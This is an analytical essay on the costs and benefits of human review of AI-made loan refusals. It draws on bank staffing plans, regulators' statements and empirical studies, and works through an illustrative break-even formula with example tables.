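For lending, the most encouraging evidence is still Tian Lu's field experiment, in which loan officers made better decisions when encouraged to question the AI. This seems to contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions do not prevent automation bias. One possible reason is that a prompt about the case at hand works better than a general warning in a training course. Another is that loan officers often have information the model lacks, while pilots watching a warning light usually have no such advantage. The evidence doesn't show which explanation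 is right.

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on results. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, but did not test either. A lender can easily give feedback after a planted error because it already knows the correct answer. Guidance should list facts a reviewer can check, such as a credit entry from an address where the applicant never lived, because a reviewer told only to "use your judgement" has nothing specific to cite when a manager questions the override.

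Some remedies need little experimental support because they remove an obvious obstacle. The lender can give reviewers access to the documents they need to check and the authority to override decisions. If it requires a written reason for overriding, it should also require one for agreeing, at least in a sample of cases. It can also stop holding defaults on reasonable overrides against reviewers, as long as it reviews the reasoning behind those overrides. None of these changes guarantees a higher catch rate, so the lender should repeat the test after making them.

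### Officials who doubt the human in the loop

In May 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB consider oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They think a firm should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as it would have done before it used AI.

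Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* overstates how far regulators agree when it treats doubts like these as their concession that oversight cannot keep up with AI agents. Part of its evidence is what banks and insurers, not regulators, said at the Bank of England's roundtables. In the US, the OCC wanted human oversight to remain embedded in workflows as of its spring 2026 report, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

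The officials are right about many uses. If a bank's language model summarises 5,000 customer complaints a day, a person who compared every summary with the original would save the bank no work, and would probably stop noticing omissions after the first hundred. A manager responsible for the process can test a sample, find that the model tends to leave out complaints about bereavement, and correct the instructions or withdraw the tool. People reviewing individual summaries can't make those changes, and few would see enough summaries to notice the pattern.

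The argument is weaker for a refused loan. A manager may reasonably be satisfied with a process that is right 98% of the time, but an applicant whose file wrongly lists someone else's missed payments is in the other 2%. Improving the process may help later applicants, but it does not get her the loan. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

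That reply still has to be consistent with the experiments, which give little reason to expect much from a hurried reviewer who sees the same file with the score at the top. The person who hears an appeal can be in a much better position, because she has fewer cases and the applicant has told her where to look. Whoever is responsible for the whole process should give her the original records and enough time, and should test her work too. One way is to submit an appeal from an invented applicant who says the missed payments belong to someone else, and see whether anyone checks the address.

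## Weighing human review against productivity goals

An underwriter who checks an old address, reads three months of bank transactions and rings the applicant may need 20 minutes for one refusal. If her time costs the lender £36 an hour, the review costs £12. Reviewing 100,000 refusals a year would cost £1.2 million and occupy about 21 full-time staff. Lenders automate partly to avoid such costs, so giving applicants the review they need reduces the saving. A lender can also save money by keeping human review but giving each reviewer more files, and applicants won't be able to tell from their letters that less time was spent on their cases.

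### Staffing plans at HSBC and Standard Chartered

HSBC, the UK's largest bank, was considering cuts that could affect about 20,000 roles, or roughly 10% of its workforce, over three to five years, according to *HSBC mulls over job cuts that could impact around 20,000 roles*, a March 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The number came from an unnamed person, and HSBC had not made a final decision. The 20,000 included people HSBC would not replace when they left and possibly staff of businesses it might sell. *HSBC considers 20,000 job cuts as AI drives overhaul of operations*, a version of the same report in Business Standard, adds that the cuts could lower annual expenses by 5% to 6%.

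HSBC's actual reductions have been much smaller. 星島頭條's *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (2026) reports that its headcount fell by 5,143 in the 18 months to June 2026. That is about 2.4% of the 210,000 people it employed at the end of 2025. The bank's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, has mostly credited its recent savings to a simpler structure with fewer duplicated roles, so the fall is weak evidence of how many people AI can replace.

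Standard Chartered, another London-based bank with much of its business in Asia, has published a target of cutting more than 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030. Reuters calculated that this would remove over 7,000 of more than 52,000 jobs, according to Aaj News' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs* (2026). In a presentation to investors, Standard Chartered (2026) included technology, operations and all support areas in these functions, and promised 20% more income per employee by 2028. Retail Banker International reports that the chief executive, Bill Winters, spoke of role reductions "in favour of the machines" and said affected staff would get retraining or help to move elsewhere. If human review takes longer than expected, managers may find a public promise to shareholders harder to revise than an internal budget.

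Some of these employees probably review decisions about customers, but the published figures do not show how many. HSBC's finance chief, Pam Kaur, named customer service, transaction monitoring and know-your-customer (KYC) teams as places where AI could cut costs. KYC teams verify who customers are and assess how likely they are to launder money, so their work can lead the bank to close an account. Standard Chartered expects its AI platform to handle routine validation and approvals, and in payments it already passes exceptions to staff.

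Both banks say that people will stay in charge. In HSBC's *Asia Seminar for Investors and Analysts* (2026), Elhedery promised to keep human judgement, decision-making and accountability "at the core". In the same speech he set a distant goal of approving credit card applications and companies' revolving credit in real time. People can't review each application at that speed, so they could only set the lending policy, monitor the results and hear appeals. That may be a good arrangement for credit cards, but it gives people a smaller role than investors or customers might have understood from his promise.

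In an April interview that HSBC published, Elhedery also said there would "always be a person to talk to". Six months later, Moneycontrol Hindi's *HSBC Layoffs* (2026) reported that the bank could cut about 70% of the financial advisers in its UK wealth business. According to LBC's *HSBC profits surge by a third as cost-cutting exceeds target*, Kaur would not comment on the reported job losses but said AI was there to help people and "not necessarily to replace humans". HSBC could keep its promise with very few advisers. To judge that promise, customers would need to know how long they would have to wait for a person and what that person would have the power to change.

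### The European Banking Authority's warning

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, responded to such plans in May 2026. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, told Bloomberg that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. According to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, she wanted checks at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. The EBA was meeting national authorities to make sure banks' staff provided enough oversight.

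A loan application illustrates why she wants several checks. Suppose one AI tool extracts income from payslips, a second calculates a score and a third drafts the decision. If each is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in about 94% of cases. An underwriter who sees only the draft decision may not be able to tell that the first tool read £1,850 as £1,350. An employee who compares a sample of extracted incomes with the payslips can find that fault before it affects many applicants.

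Merkeviciute did not specify whether people should check every case or a sample, and her interview remarks do not create a rule. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in KYC checks and fraud detection, but wanted banks to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". The EBA's autumn risk report similarly tied the benefits of AI to sound governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026), but none of these statements specifies how many reviewers a bank needs.

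### What automation has been shown to save

Banks report large savings from AI, but their figures are hard to check. Elhedery said that AI had raised productivity in KYC work for corporate clients by 55% and halved the time needed to take on a client. He also said that HSBC's monitoring was four times better at detecting financial crime, with investigations twice as fast and 70% fewer false positives (alerts about innocent customers). He did not say in the speech how productivity was measured. The gain could mean that staff handle 55% more cases in the same time, which would cut an hour's work to about 39 minutes, or that each case takes 55% less work, which would cut it to 27.

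The fall in false positives is the most interesting of these claims because it would benefit both the bank and its customers. If a bank's investigators spend half an hour on each of 1,000 false alerts a month, a 70% reduction saves 350 hours and spares 700 customers an investigation. The bank would need fewer reviewers without weakening its review. Outsiders would still need to know how HSBC counted missed crimes before accepting that detection had improved.

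Standard Chartered says its operations staff now handle 30% more work per employee than a couple of years ago. It also used AI agents to help onboard new employees in Singapore and India, which cut hiring managers' effort by 35% while people kept the final decision. This shows that a bank can save labour without removing the human decision, although onboarding paperwork is an easier case than refusing a mortgage.

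Independent researchers have found smaller gains. In *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (2019), Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser, Philipp Schnabl and James Vickery compared American online mortgage lenders with other lenders. The online lenders processed applications about 20% faster, which saved roughly ten days, and their loans did not default more often. But the researchers found no evidence that these lenders concentrated on borrowers with poor access to credit.

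Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied the US government's pandemic loans to small firms in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024). Lenders took no credit risk on these loans but chose whom to serve. The researchers found that traditional banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their loan processing. Automation made small loans easier to process and removed some opportunities for human bias.

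Speed also brought a risk of fraud in the same programme. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (2023), John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan found that signs of false applications, such as several businesses registered at one home address, were concentrated among certain online lenders. A clerk with time to check the addresses might have questioned these applications. But the government guaranteed the loans, which gave lenders little reason to pay for such checks, so the result may not apply to banks that lend at their own risk.

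These studies compare types of lender or periods before and after automation, and none of them measured what human review cost or how many wrongful refusals it prevented. The car-finance studies do not provide this evidence either, since most of the gains they found came from choosing and pricing loans better rather than from employing fewer people. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bloomberg that productivity statistics did not yet show the kind of boom that would justify replacing people with AI on a large scale. His point is a fair warning against treating a staffing target as proof of a productivity gain, although national statistics are too broad to show whether one bank's loan department has improved.

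### A break-even rule for reviewing a case

Since nobody has published these costs and benefits for a typical bank, a lender has to estimate its own. Suppose it is deciding whether underwriters should check automatic refusals before they go out. A review is worth its cost if

*p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* > *k*.

This puts money values on the earlier comparison between the errors reviewers correct and those they introduce. *p* is the chance that the refusal is wrong, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of correct refusals that reviewers wrongly overturn. *L* is the harm avoided by correcting a wrongful refusal, *M* is the harm a wrong override causes, and *k* is the cost of one review.

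The values below are invented. A wrongful refusal does £1,000 of harm, of which £200 is the lender's lost profit and £800 falls on the applicant, who may borrow at a higher rate elsewhere or go without. Reviewers wrongly overturn 4% of correct refusals, and each of those loans loses the lender £300 on average. Each review costs £12.

| Situation | *p* | *c* | *L* | Benefit before cost | Benefit after £12 cost |
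|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals, good reviewers | 5% | 60% | £1,000 | £18.60 | £6.60 |
| Ordinary refusals, weak reviewers | 5% | 30% | £1,000 | £3.60 | −£8.40 |
| Doubtful refusals, weak reviewers | 20% | 30% | £1,000 | £50.40 | £38.40 |
| Ordinary refusals, good reviewers, lender's losses only | 5% | 60% | £200 | −£5.40 | −£17.40 |

In the first row, reviewers prevent an average of £30 of harm per case (5% × 60% × £1,000) and cause £11.40 (95% × 4% × £300). The net benefit of £18.60 exceeds the £12 cost, so the review is worthwhile. It would not be if the catch rate fell below about 47%. A lender could easily fall below that rate without noticing if its managers responded to a staffing target by halving the time per file.

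Doubtful cases are worth reviewing even if the reviewers are weak. At *p* = 20%, review would still be worthwhile if reviewers caught only 30% of the errors and wrongly overturned up to 20% of the correct refusals. But the lender has to measure both rates on doubtful cases, because underwriters in the car-loan experiment did worse than the machine on complex loans.

With a better model, reviewing every refusal may not be worth the cost. If only 2% of refusals are wrong, even a reviewer who caught every error would produce a benefit of £8.24, less than her cost.

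### Whose losses the lender counts

The last row of the table shows the conflict most clearly. The reviewers are as good as in the first row and the applicants suffer the same harm, but the lender counts only its own £200. On that basis, review loses £5.40 per case before the lender pays the reviewers. A lender trying only to minimise its own costs would therefore drop the review, even though it is worth having when the applicants' losses are counted.

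Which losses the lender counts also affects which cases qualify for review. If it counts all £1,000, reviewing a refusal is worth the cost when the chance of a mistake is above about 4%. If it counts only £200, the chance has to be above 18%. Two managers using the same formula, reviewers and data can therefore disagree about nearly every ordinary refusal if they count different losses.

A regulator or court could narrow this difference by making the lender pay for its mistakes. With the other values unchanged, review breaks even for the lender when a wrongful refusal costs it £780, £580 more than its lost profit. Many applicants will never complain, and if one wronged applicant in ten obtained compensation, the average award would have to be £5,800 to have the same effect. Bhavi Mehta, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told Bloomberg that he was already talking to financial firms about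 their potential liability for relying too heavily on AI. That liability gives banks a commercial reason to pay for review, but only for errors that somebody is likely to discover.

### What the rule leaves out

The law requires some reviews regardless of the formula's result. In the EU, a lender must give consumer loan applicants a human assessment if they ask for one, even if it expects to lose money on the review. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, and according to A&O Shearman (2025), the EBA told the European Commission that the Act has no exemptions from this requirement for the financial sector. The formula is useful for deciding how much review to add to these minimums.

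The average harm *L* can also obscure rare, very large losses. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 200 costs the applicant £80,000, perhaps because she loses a house purchase and her deposit, while the other 199 do £600 of harm each. The average is just under £1,000. But a lender that studies 50 wrongful refusals has a 78% chance of seeing none of the £80,000 losses, and it will then estimate *L* at £600. This reduces the first row's benefit to £6.60 before cost, and the lender drops the review. Decisions that could cause such losses need separate treatment, even if they are a small part of the total.

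The formula also treats each case separately. A reviewer who sees five self-employed applicants refused for the same odd reason in one morning may discover a fault that affects thousands. Reporting it helps applicants whose files she never opens, but *L* does not include that benefit. Some spare capacity is also worth paying for, because *p* can rise suddenly in a crisis and the lenders in Khoei's pandemic study struggled to bring underwriters back quickly.

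Skills fade if staff rarely use them. A lender might cut its number of reviewers based on a 60% catch rate, then find two years later that those who remain catch only 40%. CoinGeek's *EU sees 'crypto,' AI as risks for money laundering, terrorism* reports that in a 2025 opinion the EBA named the three most significant risks of compliance software as a lack of in-house skills and experience, outsourcing, and automation without effective monitoring.

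Delay also costs every applicant whose file waits for a reviewer. A file that needs twenty minutes of review can wait two days in a queue. If waiting costs each applicant £7 on average, the £6.60 gain from reviewing ordinary refusals disappears. The lender might avoid much of this cost by telling the applicant immediately that the system has provisionally refused her and that a person will check the file, so she can look elsewhere while she waits. Approvals don't have to wait in the same queue.

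### The arguments over who should pay for review

In its July 2026 reply to the FSB's consultation on AI, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents banks and other capital markets firms, objected to any language that might require human oversight for all uses (GFMA, 2026). It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent tests may work as well as manual review steps that add nothing, and may be easier to sustain. It wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists.

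That last test is the right one, though it may demand more than the industry would like. If a bank wants to replace reviewers with an automated check, it must also show how many errors the check catches. GFMA also wanted the FSB to recognise that firms are best placed to develop their own ways of assessing materiality. Firms do know their systems best, but a firm that assesses materiality by its own losses will enter £200 where an applicant would enter £1,000. Someone outside the business line should therefore at least check which losses the firm counted.

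The European Banking Federation, the banks' trade body, argues that mass replacement of staff isn't happening. Sebastien de Brouwer of the federation told Bloomberg that labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions may lead banks to retrain people instead of cutting jobs. If he is right, human review and productivity goals conflict less than the headlines suggest, and banks could retrain some of those people as better reviewers. But retraining alone does not protect review, because a bank may prefer to move a former underwriter into sales.

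Supervisors who want more human checks must also consider their cost. Suppose a bank answered the EBA's call by having people review every application at three points, each time with the 60% catch rate, 4% rate of wrong overrides and £12 cost used above. The three reviews would cost £36 per case and produce only about £14 of benefit, even if the reviewers worked independently. The EBA's request makes more economic sense if banks sample the early steps, where finding one fault can improve many decisions, and reserve individual review for cases where errors are more likely. A supervisor can reasonably reply that a bank that has never measured its error rate has no basis for calling a check too expensive.

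On the consumer side, the EUobserver opinion piece *How AI is already hurting European consumers in retail finance* describes customers who have lost access to their accounts because semi-automated anti-money-laundering tools relied on poor data, and who then got no explanation or clear way to appeal. It argues that false positives hit migrants and people on low incomes hardest. It calls for the EU to extend the AI Act's high-risk duties to areas they do not cover, including access to bank accounts, home and motor insurance, and retail investment advice.

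The piece gives no count of wrongful closures, so the cost of preventing them is hard to judge. It also uses the word "semi-automated", which suggests that an employee took part in some of these decisions, so adding another might not help. But banks hold the data that would settle the question, and customers cannot supply it. *L* is also high when a bank closes someone's only account, so the cost of staff time is a weak excuse for skipping the review.

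Finance unions doubt that AI can do the work banks assume it can in their staffing plans. Nordea, a Nordic bank, plans to cut up to 1,500 jobs as it gives more tasks to AI. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish union Finansforbundet, told Bloomberg she saw no correlation between that announcement and what AI can do. Angelo Di Cristo of UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, expects a big wave of dismissals, although Europe's banks and unions agreed in 2024 to keep people "at the center of work organisation". Nordea says it will negotiate with unions and maintain appropriate human oversight in critical processes.

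Unions exist to protect their members' jobs, and an applicant's interests can differ. An applicant gains nothing when a bank keeps 50 reviewers who confirm every refusal, and she may pay for them through a higher interest rate. But Brandt's objection is to the order of the bank's steps, and it is a strong one. A bank that announces the cuts before testing the system creates pressure for the system to pass. Reviewers who expect the system to replace them may also hesitate to overrule it, or may overrule it too often to prove their worth. Either reaction would distort the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides, which the bank should use to decide whether to cut the reviewers.

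### Whether better targeting resolves the conflict

All four groups could accept some form of targeted review, in which people examine fewer cases but choose them better. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a month, 500 of them wrongly. Using warning signs such as conflicting reports from two credit agencies, it picks out 2,000 refusals, of which 20% are wrong, compared with only 1.25% of the other 8,000. The other values are the same as in the first row of the table.

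| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 2,000 | Review the 2,000 for twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | £120,000 | £24,000 | £48,000 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 300 | 240 | 320 |
| Correct refusals wrongly overturned | 380 | 64 | 64 |
| Benefit after staff cost | £66,000 | £196,800 | £252,800 |

Targeted review cuts the staff cost by 80% and corrects 240 of the 300 errors full review would find. It also prevents more than 300 wrong overrides. If the lender spends a quarter of the saving on giving reviewers twice as much time, and this raises the catch rate to 80%, they would correct more errors than full review at less than half the cost. The lender would have to test the assumed 80% catch rate, since reviewers with more time may use it on the wrong documents.

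In this example, targeting greatly reduces the conflict between lender and applicant. They now agree on which files to review but disagree on how long the underwriter should spend on each. Reviewing the 2,000 targeted cases for the usual 20 minutes each produces a benefit of £2.40 per case even for a lender that counts only its own £200 loss, so it would choose that review without pressure from a regulator. Doubling the time turns that benefit into a loss of £1.60, so this lender would stop at 20 minutes, even though the longer review produces £28 more benefit per case when the applicants' losses are counted.

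The conflict also affects the 8,000 applicants whose files nobody opens. A hundred of them are wrongly refused, and full review would have corrected 60 of those refusals. Without it, these applicants have to notice the mistake and appeal. The lender should therefore spend some of the money it saves on clear refusal letters and well-staffed appeals, rather than give shareholders the whole saving partly at these applicants' expense.

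Targeting works only if files with warning signs are more likely to contain errors. If the 2,000 files were no more likely to contain errors than the rest, reviewers would correct 60 wrongful refusals instead of 240, and the benefit after cost would fall from £196,800 to £13,200. The lender's reports would show 2,000 reviewed cases either way, so the lender has to keep paying someone to examine a random sample of the files without warning signs to find out whether targeting works.

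AI can also make each review cheaper by gathering documents and highlighting inconsistent figures. This helps if the reviewer spends the time saved judging the case. Suppose a generated summary halves the cost of reviewing an ordinary refusal to £6, but reviewers trust it too readily and their catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The benefit after cost drops from £6.60 to £2.60 per case. A manager who tracks only cost per case would record a 50% productivity gain, even though reviewers now miss a third of the wrongful refusals they used to correct.
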